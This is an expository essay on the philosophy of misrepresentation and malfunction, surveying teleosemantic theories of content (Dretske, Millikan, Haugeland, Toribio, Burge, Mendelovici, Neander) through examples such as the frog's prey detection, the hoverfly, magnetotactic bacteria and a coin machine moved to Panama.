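# Misrepresentation and malfunction: when an error is a failure, and which part of a perceiving and acting system is at fault

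## What it means for a perceiving and acting system to go wrong

Misrepresentation and malfunction are two ways in which a system that perceives and acts can go wrong. A system misrepresents when one of its internal states represents the world incorrectly. It malfunctions when one of its parts cannot do its job because of that part's condition. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Philosophers of mind and of biology developed the distinction mainly for animals, but it applies equally well to a person who misjudges a stair or an automated car that brakes too late.

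*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), a study of the frog's optic nerve, describes how frogs choose food only by size and movement. A frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and it will starve when surrounded by food that keeps still. So when a pellet swings past, the frog snaps at it and gets no food.

We can ask of this error whether any part of the frog failed at its function, and whether the error belongs to the eyes and the nerves behind them or to the machinery that shot out the tongue. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because the eyes may be in perfect order and still have supplied a bad signal, and the tongue may have struck exactly where it should have, given that signal.

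### Function and malfunction

A part's function is what the part is for. A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and adds a little to its owner's weight, and only the pumping is its function. Most philosophers who use functions to explain mental content draw this line by history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). On their "selected effects" account, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led selection to favour them. Ancestral hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, not by thumping. Natural selection is the central case, but some versions count learning as a form of selection too, and it seems reasonable to treat the training of a machine in the same way. Artefacts get their functions from designers: a trackpad is for moving a cursor. (A designer's intentions cannot explain where content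 comes from in the first place, since an intention already has content. They are good enough for settling whether a trackpad is broken.)

A part malfunctions when its own state prevents it from performing its function. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin. A man's gland keeps that function even if internal damage stops it from secreting any, because it belongs to a kind that selection favoured for this effect. Without that link to the kind, we would have no grounds for calling the gland defective rather than just unusual.

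A part can fail to produce its effect without malfunctioning. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, mentions a heart in perfect order that does not pump enough blood under extreme pressure. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Justin Garson accordingly treat malfunction as a constitutional inability, meaning that the part's own makeup leaves it unable to perform its function. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) partly share this view in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*. The cause can still come from outside, as when a pathogen damages an organ and leaves it malfunctioning.

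No part can do its job everywhere, so an inability counts as a malfunction only relative to some set of conditions. For Millikan and Garson, these are the normal conditions, under which parts of that kind performed their function on the occasions that explain their selection. Normal conditions need not be the usual ones. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. Even if nine slaps in ten were false alarms, danger would still be a normal condition for the success of diving, because only the dives that got a beaver away from danger explain why the habit lasted.

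A sound part can yield a bad result in an uncooperative environment, which is one that lacks the normal conditions. Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, distinguish four ways in which things go wrong for an organism, and they separate a broken mechanism from one working outside the conditions that shaped it. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, recounts their examples. One strain of mice has faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, and grows obese. Male glow-worms near human settlements have no defect and would do well in a dark field, but they fail to find mates because artificial light swamps the glow they are looking for.

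### Where the accounts of function disagree

Selected effects is not the only account of function, and its rivals give different verdicts on what counts as a malfunction.

On the causal-role account, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system that an investigator wants to explain. This definition doesn't depend on the part's history, so it can be used when that history is unknown. But the account has difficulty with malfunction. If a part's functions are among the things it can actually do, then a gland that can no longer secrete melatonin no longer has that function, and so cannot be failing at it. Some defenders accept this consequence and hold that biology can manage without a notion of malfunction. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, presses a second worry. Nearly every part contributes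 to something, so the account has to rely on what investigators find worth explaining, but whether a heart is failing should not depend on who is studying it.

Christopher Boorse's statistical account, which he developed for medicine, defines a part's normal function as its statistically typical contribution to survival or reproduction within a reference class, such as one age group of one sex of a species. An internal state is pathological if it reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency. This allows for malfunction, since one individual can fall below the rest. But the account wrongly counts a disorder as normal when everyone has it. Veit gives the example of a parasite that has infested a whole population for generations. The infested state is then typical, although biologists would still regard the hosts as diseased.

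The selected-effects account has awkward cases of its own. Vestigial organs have no function left to fail at and can still do harm. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have favoured any part of the brain for it, so dyslexia would not count as a malfunction. (A version that admits learning as a kind of selection is better placed here.)

People who agree on selection can still disagree about whether a polar bear in the Sahara is malfunctioning. On Garson's definition, nothing in the bear malfunctions, at least at first, because its organs could still do their work in the Arctic. Oderberg and colleagues accept this as a technical usage, but think that a bear that can no longer regulate its temperature is malfunctioning in a plain sense. Garson's usage is better for telling a fault in the part from a fault in the surroundings, because the broader usage applies "malfunction" to both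 the overheated bear and the damaged gland.

The history of selection still leaves a good deal to judgement. Winning imagines mice whose hearing has become attuned, over many generations, to one band of frequencies because the hawks that hunt them are loud in that band. Then a mutation makes some hawks almost silent in it, and the mice miss them. Winning argues that the mice's hearing malfunctions when a quiet hawk comes if its function is to detect hawks, but not if its function is to detect sounds in general, or predators that are noisy in that band. The history of selection fits all of these descriptions. One can reply that noisy hawks were part of the normal conditions, so the mice are healthy animals in an unfavourable environment however one words the function. Their ears are undamaged and would still pick up any hawk of the old kind. That seems right for this case, but someone still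 has to decide how broadly to describe the normal conditions.

### Producers, consumers and content

To assign an error to one part of a system, we need a way to divide the system up. The most widely used division is Millikan's, which distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. A representation is an internal state that stands for some state of affairs and that the system uses as such. The producer generates the representation, and the consumer uses it to guide behaviour. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the prey-catching system, the motor mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. The division also applies to signals between animals. When a beaver slaps its tail and other beavers dive, the beaver that slaps is the producer and those that dive are the consumers.

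The content of a representation is what it represents as being the case, which determines what would make it true or false. A misrepresentation is a representation whose content is false on a given occasion, whatever the cause, so the system need not be damaged. This definition doesn't settle whether the frog misrepresents the pellet, because philosophers dispute whether the frog's signal means that food is present or only that something small, dark and moving is present.

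Teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of its producers or consumers. Their appeal is easiest to see from the problems a theory faces when it leaves functions out.

### Why a theory of content has to leave room for error

The simplest proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, is that a representation means whatever causes it. In its strict form, a type of state means that a certain kind of thing is present if and only if every state of that type is caused by the presence of such a thing. The theory sounds plausible for a smoke alarm, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that it makes error impossible.

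Joan sees a small fox in poor light and comes to believe that there is a cat, a belief that cats usually cause in her. We would like to say that her belief is about a cat and is false. But on the crude theory, the belief cannot mean that a cat is present, because its cause is not always a cat. The best candidate for something that always causes it is "a cat or a small fox", so that is what the belief means. Since there is a small fox, the belief is true. The same reasoning applies to any other stray cause. Whatever causes the belief is added to the list of things that make it true, so every would-be error counts as a correct representation.

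This is the disjunction problem, named after the "or" in the unwanted content. Toribio describes it as a failure to distinguish a true use of a symbol that means "cow or horse in the dark" from a false use of a symbol that means "cow".

The problem affects how we assign blame as well as the theory of meaning. Suppose Joan puts out a saucer of milk for the cat. On the crude theory her belief was true, so anything that went wrong must have gone wrong afterwards, in how she acted on it. The producer could never be at fault for a false representation, and every mistake would be due to the consumer or the world.

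Functions can explain misrepresentation because a thing can have a function without performing it. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of teleosemantics, began with a relation he called indication. A state indicates that a cat is present only if a cat is present, so indication can't be false. But a state with the function of indicating cats can still occur when there is no cat. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so a fox doesn't become part of a belief's content just by having caused the belief once. On a related proposal, the content of a perceptual state is whatever can cause it when the perceptual system is performing its function, or when conditions are best for doing so. This excludes small foxes seen in poor light. It is hard to specify the best conditions without already assuming what the state is supposed to mean.

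### Four falls on a staircase

Toribio uses a set of small examples to distinguish misrepresentation from malfunction. There are twelve steps from her front door down to the street, and in each example she falls.

In one case, an optical illusion makes a woman see ten steps when there are twelve. She misrepresents the steps even though her eyes and brain are working as they are supposed to, because they give the wrong number under these particular conditions. In a second case, a sudden neural accident gives her double vision. She again misrepresents what is in front of her, but this time because her visual system is malfunctioning. In a third case, she sees all twelve steps correctly but falls because of bad arthritis. This is not misrepresentation, since her visual system, the producer of the representation, worked properly and the fault was in her joints.

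In the fourth and last case, a healthy walker sees the twelve steps correctly and puts a foot squarely on the fifth, but the step gives way.

| Cause of the fall | Is the representation false? | Is a part broken? | Is the environment uncooperative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusion | Yes | No | Yes, for seeing |
| Double vision after a neural accident | Yes | Yes, the visual system | No |
| Arthritis | No | Yes, the joints | No |
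| A step that gives way | No | No | Yes, for walking |

The middle two columns include every combination of yes and no, which is the best evidence that misrepresentation and damage are separate matters. An investigator can't infer either one from the other. The last column needs its qualifications because surroundings can suit one part of the system and not another. For example, the illusion removes the conditions that seeing depends on, although the stairs can still be walked on normally. With the rotten step, the conditions for seeing are good, but the step can't support a person.

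Arthritis and an illusion can both contribute to the same fall, so two rows of the table can apply to a single case. Whether the rotten step involves misrepresentation depends on how much the walker's representation includes, so the "no" in the first column rests on an assumption about content. If the walker represents only the number and position of the steps, the representation is true. If it also includes that each step will bear a person's weight, it is false, and the case resembles the illusion, in which misleading surroundings cause a sound perceiver to form a false representation.

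Whether the walker on the rotten step made a mistake is a separate question. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the nature of mistakes in nature*, compare two climbers who die on Everest. One went without training, proper gear or a guide; the other prepared well and was killed by a sudden avalanche. They argue that only the unprepared climber made a mistake, because only his death came about through his own doing. The walker looks more like the well-prepared climber. But he did put his foot there, and Oderberg and colleagues elsewhere define a mistake loosely, as an organism doing something that threatens its ability to act effectively. The step might count as a mistake under that definition. They apply the word to a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball, even though nothing is wrong with the hen. The choice of label matters little as long as the table's entries stay fixed.

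The illusion is the case that causes trouble for theories of content, because the person who sees ten steps is wrong even though nothing in her is malfunctioning. A theory that explains correct representation by a visual system performing its function can easily go on to explain false representation by that system malfunctioning, and Toribio thinks teleological accounts are prone to do this. Toribio concludes that such accounts can accommodate her error, though not every kind of error.

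## Can a system that works properly still be mistaken?

Dretske and Millikan each tried to explain how a person can be mistaken when nothing in her is malfunctioning, as with the woman who sees ten steps where there are twelve. John Haugeland argued that no biological theory could explain this, and Tyler Burge argued that accuracy is not a biological function.

### Error as an unperformed function

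Dretske's 1986 account starts from a strict notion of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an event of type R indicates a state of affairs C if and only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one. The probability has to be one only while certain background conditions, which Dretske calls channel conditions, hold. For example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button as long as the wiring is sound. If a short circuit sets off the bell, the ringing doesn't indicate that someone is pressing the button, so it isn't a false indication.

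A state can indicate only what is true, so Dretske equated a state's content with what it has the function of indicating. A state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

Dretske's formula leaves open why a system failed to perform its function. Suppose the doorbell's function is to indicate visitors. A short circuit will ring it when nobody has come, and so will a branch that the wind blows against the button. Both rings fail to indicate a visitor, but only the short circuit involves a fault in the bell. The formula therefore separates misrepresentation from malfunction, provided that the bell's function really is to indicate visitors. If its function is only to indicate that something has pushed the button, the branch produces a correct ring. Dretske himself recognized this difficulty in the case of a bacterium that steers by magnetism.

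Dretske's remedy was to propose that a creature's state has a definite content only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Oddly, this means that while the creature is still learning, a stray cause of the state helps to settle what the state means, but later the same cause produces a mistake. Fodor objected that any line between the two periods would be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the requirement seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate perceptual systems, which is hard to accept. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content.

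### Failure with nothing broken

Millikan's account doesn't need the learning requirement, because on her account performing a function depends partly on the surroundings. Millikan (1990) illustrates this in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. It also darts after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges.

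The male fly sets off on a straight course to intercept his target rather than steering towards it. This works because females are all about the same size, so males first see them at about 0.7 metres, and because females cruise at about 8 metres per second. Given the male's own constant acceleration, geometry fixes the turn he has to make. It equals the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. For an image at 60 degrees that moves at 100 degrees per second, the turn is 130 degrees. According to the biologists Collett and Land, males follow exactly this rule whether the target is a female, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

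Millikan calls the rule that relates a male fly's turn to an image on his retina the proximal rule. It serves a distal rule, which is to catch any female that comes into view. Following each rule is a function of the mechanism, because the males that left offspring followed both. Success at the proximal rule depends almost entirely on whether the fly's body is working properly, but success at the distal rule also depends on the wind and on the females' size, speed and willingness. A healthy male that chases a bird follows the proximal rule but fails at the distal one, even though nothing in him is broken. A blind male fails at both because he is malfunctioning.

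Millikan adds a case in which the wind blows a fly round to the right heading. The fly then conforms to the rule by accident and displays no competence. The result, good or bad, therefore doesn't prove whether the parts behind it work. Failure can also be common. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but the tail's function is still to get them there.

A learning mechanism can also work properly and still be mistaken. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will refuse anything that tastes like it. If a rat eats soap and then comes down with an unrelated infection, it will avoid soap, although the soap did it no harm. The mechanism has worked just as it did in the ancestors it saved from poison. If the rat had eaten corn instead, and had no other food, the aversion could starve it.

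These are failures to follow a rule, and explaining false perceptions and beliefs takes a further step. For Millikan, the content of a representation is the state of affairs it must correspond to for its consumer to do its job in the normal way. The correspondence only had to hold often enough in the past for the consumer to benefit, so a sound visual system can produce a signal that now corresponds to nothing. Toribio reads Millikan's 1984 book as saying the same about belief, so that a false belief may come from a malfunction in the evolved structures or from a change in the usual conditions around them. In her 1989 paper *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan points out that a device working under abnormal conditions can make products that cannot perform their own functions. On this view, the woman's belief that there are ten steps fails to perform its function even though the mechanism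 that produced it is healthy.

### Haugeland's butterflies

Haugeland's essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) denies that biology can supply a distinction of this kind. He imagines a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The birds have a mechanism for detecting yellow butterflies and avoiding them. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Another healthy bird accepts a rare orange one that is poisonous. Haugeland holds that there are no grounds for saying that either bird made a mistake. Going by the passage that Toribio quotes, his argument runs roughly like this:

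1. If biology alone fixes what a bird's response means, the response means whatever elicits it in normal birds under normal conditions.
2. What elicits avoidance in normal birds under normal conditions is a yellow butterfly, poisonous or not.
3. So the response means that a yellow butterfly is present, and it was correct about the harmless one.
4. The same reasoning covers anything else that a healthy bird does under normal conditions, so biology has no room for a system that functions properly and still misinforms.
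5. Truth requires a standard by which a system in good working order can be wrong.

Conclusion: biological norms cannot be the norms of truth.

Millikan would reject the first premise. On her account, the normal conditions for avoidance are those that had to hold for it to do its job on the occasions that explain why the mechanism spread. When a bird avoids a harmless butterfly, it only loses a meal, so those occasions don't explain the spread. The occasions that do are ones where poison was present, so poison is among the normal conditions for avoidance to succeed. The bird that rejects a harmless butterfly is in the same position as the hoverfly that chases a pebble. Haugeland's normal conditions include good light but leave out the poison, and the argument depends on that omission.

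The argument still counts against theories that define a perceptual state's content only in terms of the system that produces it. If the visual system's job is to pick out yellow butterflies, and the content of a perceptual state is whatever can cause it while the system is doing that job, then both birds saw correctly.

The orange butterfly is harder for Millikan too. The mechanism in the story detects yellow, and it did not respond to this butterfly. That lack of response can be false only if some other part of the bird uses it as a sign that an insect is safe. If the bird has a separate signal for edible insects, that signal was false. Haugeland's description is compatible with either arrangement.

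### Toribio's three kinds of wrongness

Toribio agrees with Haugeland that a theory must distinguish faults from mistakes made by a system that is working properly, but argues that biological theories can do so. In her version of the story, the birds have come to use yellow as a sign of poison, and success in foraging makes the sign right. A bird that avoids a harmless butterfly acts as if its surroundings had not changed, and may go hungry as a result. This error is not due to any fault in the bird. Toribio calls it mindless misrepresentation, and puts the illusion on the staircase in the same class.

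In Toribio's view, biological theories cannot explain a stronger kind of error, which she calls cognitive error. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. The assertion is false even if Joe never acts on it and never has anything to do with any of the three cities. We can also ask him for his reasons, and he could see for himself where they fail. He should have done better, which nobody would say of the bird.

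This gives Toribio three categories: malfunction, mindless misrepresentation and cognitive error. She supports the division with cases from criminal law. Mrs Griffiths, an 85-year-old with senile dementia, suffocated her sleeping granddaughter because she took the baby for a wild animal. The law does not hold her responsible, and Toribio compares her to a faulty gas heater that kills people with carbon monoxide. Ngok Keir, in Sudan, heard noises outside his house, threw his fish spear at what he took to be a marauding monkey, and killed a woman who was harvesting grain. Monkeys often came to that field and it was legal to spear them, so the court found him not guilty. Toribio likens mindless misrepresentation to his case, because he was sane but mistaken, and his ignorance excused him. Cognitive error corresponds to the sane criminal whom the law punishes.

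The parallel is loose in places. Griffiths misrepresented the child because of a malfunction, and Toribio grants in a footnote that a malfunction can produce mindless misrepresentation, so the categories overlap. The ordinary criminal need not misrepresent anything. Toribio admits that the comparison may look stretched here, but answers that the criminal and Joe both break a commitment. A better match for Joe might be a man who threw the spear without looking when he could easily have looked. Toribio also tends to treat reasoning one's way to a mistake as the same thing as being to blame for it. Keir was not to blame, even though he reasoned his way to the monkey from the noises, as Joe reasoned his way to St. Louis.

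Toribio's argument that biology cannot account for cognitive error relies on a test from the philosopher Charles Taylor. If two people have quarrelled, "I'm sorry" can reconcile them because of what the words mean. A loud explosion nearby might also reconcile them, by frightening them into each other's company, but the explosion means nothing and is "right" only in its effect. Toribio thinks that teleological theories define rightness by effects, as with the explosion, and so do not account for the kind of rightness that Joe's assertion lacks.

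This seems too quick. Beavers that dived at a warning slap escaped because there really was danger at that time and place. The match between signal and danger explains why diving worked, which is the direction of explanation Taylor asks for. Toribio could still reply that we identify the relevant match by looking at which effects were beneficial. Joe also remains a difficult case, since the size of St. Louis may never have made a difference to what he or his ancestors did.

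*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on Haugeland's work, sets out his explanation of how a perceiver that is working properly can still be wrong. He distinguishes two kinds of skill. Mundane skills are abilities to recognise and handle things, and constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether the results fit the standards for things of that kind. Suppose someone recognises a distant animal as a deer, then walks closer and recognises it as a cow. The two findings conflict only for someone who insists that deer don't turn into cows, and then the many later findings of "cow" count against the one earlier finding of "deer". On this view a hoverfly cannot be mistaken about a pebble, because it has no standards to hold its findings to. The account is close to the demand that a system be able to detect its own errors.

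The essay's objection to Haugeland is that his standards cannot themselves turn out to be false. If every cat turned out to have been a robot all along, he would have to say there had never been any cats. Most people would say there were cats and we had been wrong about them.

### A coin machine in Panama

An artefact in good repair can clearly still get something wrong. Daniel Dennett's example is an American soft-drink machine with a device that enters an accepting state when a quarter goes in. Certain worthless slugs will put the device into the same state even when it is working as its engineers intended. These acceptances are errors because the designers and owners wanted the device to detect quarters.

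Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because US mints struck them from the same stock, so the machine accepts both. In Panama it is used to detect quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a US quarter, which was correct in the United States, is now a mistake.

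Dennett holds that whether the machine is right or mistaken when it accepts its first coin in Panama depends on why it is there. If the local franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

The example shows that Haugeland's first premise is false of artefacts. If the accepting state meant whatever elicits it in working machines, it would mean "quarter or slug", but human purposes exclude the slugs. Haugeland could say that human purposes already have content, whereas evolution has no purposes. Dretske draws a line at the same place, because he thinks people merely assign functions to machines, while an animal's internal states have functions of their own. Dennett rejects this distinction. He thinks natural selection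 "chooses" an organ for one of its effects much as the franchise chose the machine, and that human thoughts get their content in this way too. He accepts the consequence that, where two accounts of what selection favoured are both well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. There would then also be no fact about whether the animal was mistaken.

Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that incomplete evidence about a history does not make the history itself indeterminate. She allows that what selection favoured is often vague, but thinks that each such vagueness is local and that most functions are determinate within fairly narrow limits. She draws a comparison with the circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer. The diagram is useful because it describes how the dryer is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works now.

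The coin machine example mostly supports Millikan. If the franchise sent a letter explaining why the machine was moved to Panama, that letter settles the question even if it has since been lost. If the machine arrived by accident and has only just come into use, there may be no exact moment at which its function changes, so Dennett is right about the first few coins. Both agree that the machine's internal workings don't settle its function, so an engineer who took it apart in Panama would find nothing to show that the last quarter was an error.

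### Burge on accuracy and survival

Burge's objection would stand even if selection fixed every function precisely. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he agrees that perception has a representational function, which is to represent things accurately. But he denies that this function reduces to any biological one, as Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, explains. Burge sees a "root mismatch" between success in representing and success in biology. The reasoning can be put as follows:

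1. The biological function of a part is some effect that helped ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. A representation is accurate if it matches the world, whether or not this has any practical effect.
3. An accurate representation can be useless to an animal, and an inaccurate one can serve it well.

Conclusion: accuracy is not a biological function, and inaccuracy is not a biological failure.

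The third premise is true of single occasions. The walker on the rotten step saw it correctly and fell anyway. A bird that flees from a harmless butterfly may escape a hawk by chance.

Teleosemantic theories predict these cases, though, so the cases cannot refute them. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, uses the alarm calls of monkeys that run into trees at a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The truth condition of each call is the circumstance in which the monkeys' response would be appropriate to their survival. A leopard call is therefore true when there is a leopard, even if the monkey that hears it slips and falls from the tree, and false when there is no leopard, even if climbing the tree saves the monkey from a flood. The call's content depends on what the response is good for in general, not on the outcome on one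 occasion.

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, show how the two kinds of failure can occur separately in a single device. A car's headlights come on when a sensor signals that the light has dropped below some level. The signal succeeds if it corresponds to the actual light level, and fails if it is a false positive or a false negative. The headlights succeed if the driver can see the road. They may fail because the signal failed first, or because a bulb has blown even though the signal was right. The functions of the sensor and the lamps are enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

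In a related objection, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin grant that selection can give an internal state the job of guiding responses to things in the world, but deny that this makes the state true or false. Mann and Pain agree that correlation is not enough to make a state true or false. Tree rings correlate with the age of trees, but a tree with a missing ring has not misrepresented its age. But they reply that in Millikan's theory the sender and receiver have adapted to each other, and the receiver's function fixes what each signal is supposed to correspond to. A bee's dance is supposed to correspond to the location of food because that is how it guides other bees there, so the dance is false if there is no food at the location it indicates.

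Burge's conclusion also may not follow from his premises. Even if accuracy isn't defined by its usefulness, it may be what made perceptual systems useful. Hearts helped animals survive by pumping, and eyes may have helped them by representing distances and shapes accurately. In that case, selection favoured eyes partly for their accuracy. Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments against reducing representational function to biological function and finds none of them convincing.

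Burge still has a point about explanation, since a psychologist can work out why people misjudge distances in fog without knowing whether judging distance well ever helped anyone to have children. But the two questions can be separate even if the standard of accuracy has a biological origin. The teleosemantic replies are weakest where inaccuracy is regularly useful. They tie truth to the conditions that made a response successful in the past, so a kind of error that regularly helped is likely to count as true on these accounts.

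### Getting things wrong in the same way every time

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, bases an objection on such cases. In statistics, a test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An aptitude test might reliably give the same students the same scores but measure only their parents' income. Mendelovici thinks a representation can likewise be reliable but false. It reliably misrepresents a property if most or all of the things it attributes the property to lack it, and it would make the same false attribution again in the same sort of circumstances.

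Colour is Mendelovici's main example. Some philosophers believe that physical objects reflect light in various ways but do not have the colours we experience them as having. If they are right, our visual experience wrongly presents a tomato as red every time we see one. The staircase illusion, by contrast, is an occasional error by a visual system that usually counts steps correctly. In this paper, she argues only that a theory of content should not rule out the view that objects are colourless, and doesn't try to prove that view.

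Teleological theories come close to ruling out systematic error in a perceptual system that works properly. Even if colours don't exist, seeing your car as red helps you find it in a car park, as long as you see it as red each time. Tasting sugary things as sweet and many poisons as bitter would help you choose between them even if sweetness and bitterness were not real properties of food. Survival depends on the representations differing when the things differ, so such errors would have been as useful to our ancestors as accurate perception. But then the state we call an experience of red helped them by tracking a kind of surface, so a teleological theory will say that it represents that kind of surface and will count the experience as true.

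Defenders can suggest that objects had colours when selection settled what our experiences mean, but have since lost them. Our experiences would then be false in the same way every time. Mendelovici replies that the error could not last, because the experiences would remain useful by tracking surfaces, and our descendants' experiences would come to represent those surfaces and be true again. The defenders' suggestion also implies that our ancestors saw colours correctly when selection was at work, which nobody who doubts the existence of colours has in mind.

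Other theories that ground content in causes or correlations have similar trouble. Fodor, for instance, proposed that when both cats and foxes can cause a thought, it is about cats if foxes cause it only because cats do, and cats would cause it even if foxes didn't. But if there are no colours, redness never causes experiences of red, so the experiences that surfaces cause can't depend on it in the way Fodor requires. Mendelovici traces the trouble to these theories' shared assumption that a representation can be false only where there is also a "nonsemantic defect", meaning something wrong besides the falsehood itself. Such a defect might be damage, or surroundings that differ from those in which the content was settled, but a system can misrepresent reliably without either.

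Millikan can explain how a healthy bird is wrong about a harmless butterfly, because a normal condition is missing. She has no similar explanation for a healthy perceiver who is wrong even when every normal condition is present, so this case is a stronger challenge to her account. Haugeland asked for something close to such an explanation when he said that an account of objectivity is fatally flawed if it cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong.

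Millikan's theory can accommodate more reliable misrepresentation than Mendelovici's argument suggests. By Mendelovici's definition, a representation reliably misrepresents if most of the things it represents as having a property lack that property. Most of what a male hoverfly chases is not a female, and he will chase a dried pea every time. If his internal state represents females, it is usually false in a regular way, and this could continue as long as a few chases succeed. So a teleological theory can allow a representation to be wrong nearly always, but it cannot easily allow one that has been wrong on every occasion in its history, because there would be no correct occasions to fix its content.

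This problem is more serious if we have some other way of knowing what the representation means. We have no other way with the hoverfly, so if its signal had never coincided with a female, we would have no reason to say that it meant "female". With colour, many people think that their own experience shows them what redness would be, and that redness isn't a way of reflecting light. Someone who trusts this will think the teleological verdict is wrong. A defender of the theory can reply that introspection is a poor guide to content, and that experiences of red have been true of surfaces all along.

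### Sorting failures by organism and environment

The obese mouse and the glow-worm under artificial light come from a classification that does not use the notion of representational content. In *Biological Criteria of Disease*, Matthewson and Griffiths derive their four ways of going wrong from two sources of norms that biology recognises. They sort cases by whether the organism or its environment has departed from the normal. Their concern is medicine, and they hold that an organism cannot be in a pathological state unless something has gone wrong for it in purely biological terms. They accept that values are also part of the concept of disease, especially for human beings.

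We can sort many of the cases above by asking the same two questions, whether the animal is normal and whether its environment is. A blind hoverfly in its usual environment is itself abnormal, whereas a healthy hoverfly among females of an unusual size is in an abnormal environment. Both can be abnormal at once, as when a fly with poor sight meets females that are too large.

But we can't tell from this sorting whether anything was misrepresented. The illusion and the rotten step fall into the same class, though only the illusion involves a false representation of the stairs. Similarly, two birds may be equally healthy even if one goes hungry because it can't catch any butterflies and the other because it rejects harmless ones.

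Haugeland's bird is difficult to classify. It works properly and lives where its ancestors lived, among yellow butterflies, most of them poisonous and a few harmless. If "normal" describes the habitat, both the bird and its environment are normal even when the bird meets a harmless butterfly. If "normal" describes the single encounter, as it does for Millikan, a normal condition is missing because this butterfly has no poison. The bird's response is then a failure in an uncooperative environment. It is also a false representation if it means that the butterfly is poisonous, but not if it means that the butterfly is yellow.

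## How the content of a signal decides which part is at fault

Two people can agree about everything that happened to an animal, including which of its parts are damaged, and still disagree about where the error occurred. They disagree because they interpret one of the animal's signals differently, as with the bird and the harmless butterfly.

### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Dretske's bacterium is about the simplest example. Certain ocean bacteria live without oxygen and contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. Magnetic north pulls on these magnets and steers the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this appears to be an example.

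To find which part made the mistake, we can treat the magnets as a sensor and the machinery that moves the bacterium as the consumer of its signal. No part is broken, whichever function we assign to the sensor. If its function is to indicate water without oxygen, the error lies in the sensor, because its signal was false. If its function is to indicate magnetic north at that spot, the signal was true, because the bar magnet had changed the direction of the field there. The error then lies in how the machinery used the signal, since following the field no longer led to safety. One could equally attribute the error to the surroundings, because the machinery used the signal as such machinery always had.

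The sensor's function might also be to indicate the north of the Earth's own field. On that description, the bar magnet makes the signal false, but other mishaps do not. If someone carried the bacterium to the other hemisphere, where following the Earth's field north means swimming up, the signal would still be true of the field, though false of the oxygen.

Dretske concluded that he could not count the bacterium as a clear case of error. The bacterium can detect oxygen-free water only through the magnetic field, so if selection favoured its ancestors for indicating the water, it also favoured them for indicating the field. A second sensor wouldn't remove the difficulty, because if the bacterium could also find its way down by sensing that the light was dimming, we could still say that its internal state indicates "magnetic north or reduced light".

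Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, because it concerns how a state can be about something far along the causal chain rather than the nearer things that carry information about it. The problem also arises for people, so it would remain even if bacteria represented nothing. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state has to represent a chair and not a pattern of light on your retinas, or it would make no sense to walk over and sit on it.

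### One function with several true descriptions

Karen Neander's *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) explains why a trait's selection history alone doesn't pick out one description of its function. She imagines a population of antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered form increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes move to higher ground with richer summer pasture. The better food made them healthier and more likely to survive and breed. All of these effects helped the altered haemoglobin spread, so "it increases oxygen uptake" and "it gives access to better pasture" are both true descriptions of its function.

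The frog's visual system has a similar history. Its response to small, dark, moving things helped frogs catch and eat them, and the food helped the frogs survive and breed. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes the possible contents of the frog's signal as steps in a series. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Neander called contents near the visible features "low" and those near the eventual benefit "high".

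Fodor had raised a related worry, but he assumed, unrealistically, that flies and small, dark, moving things were always the same things in the frog's habitat. Neander's difficulty would arise even if the air were full of inedible specks, because the look of a fly and its food value would still both have contributed to the same successful catches.

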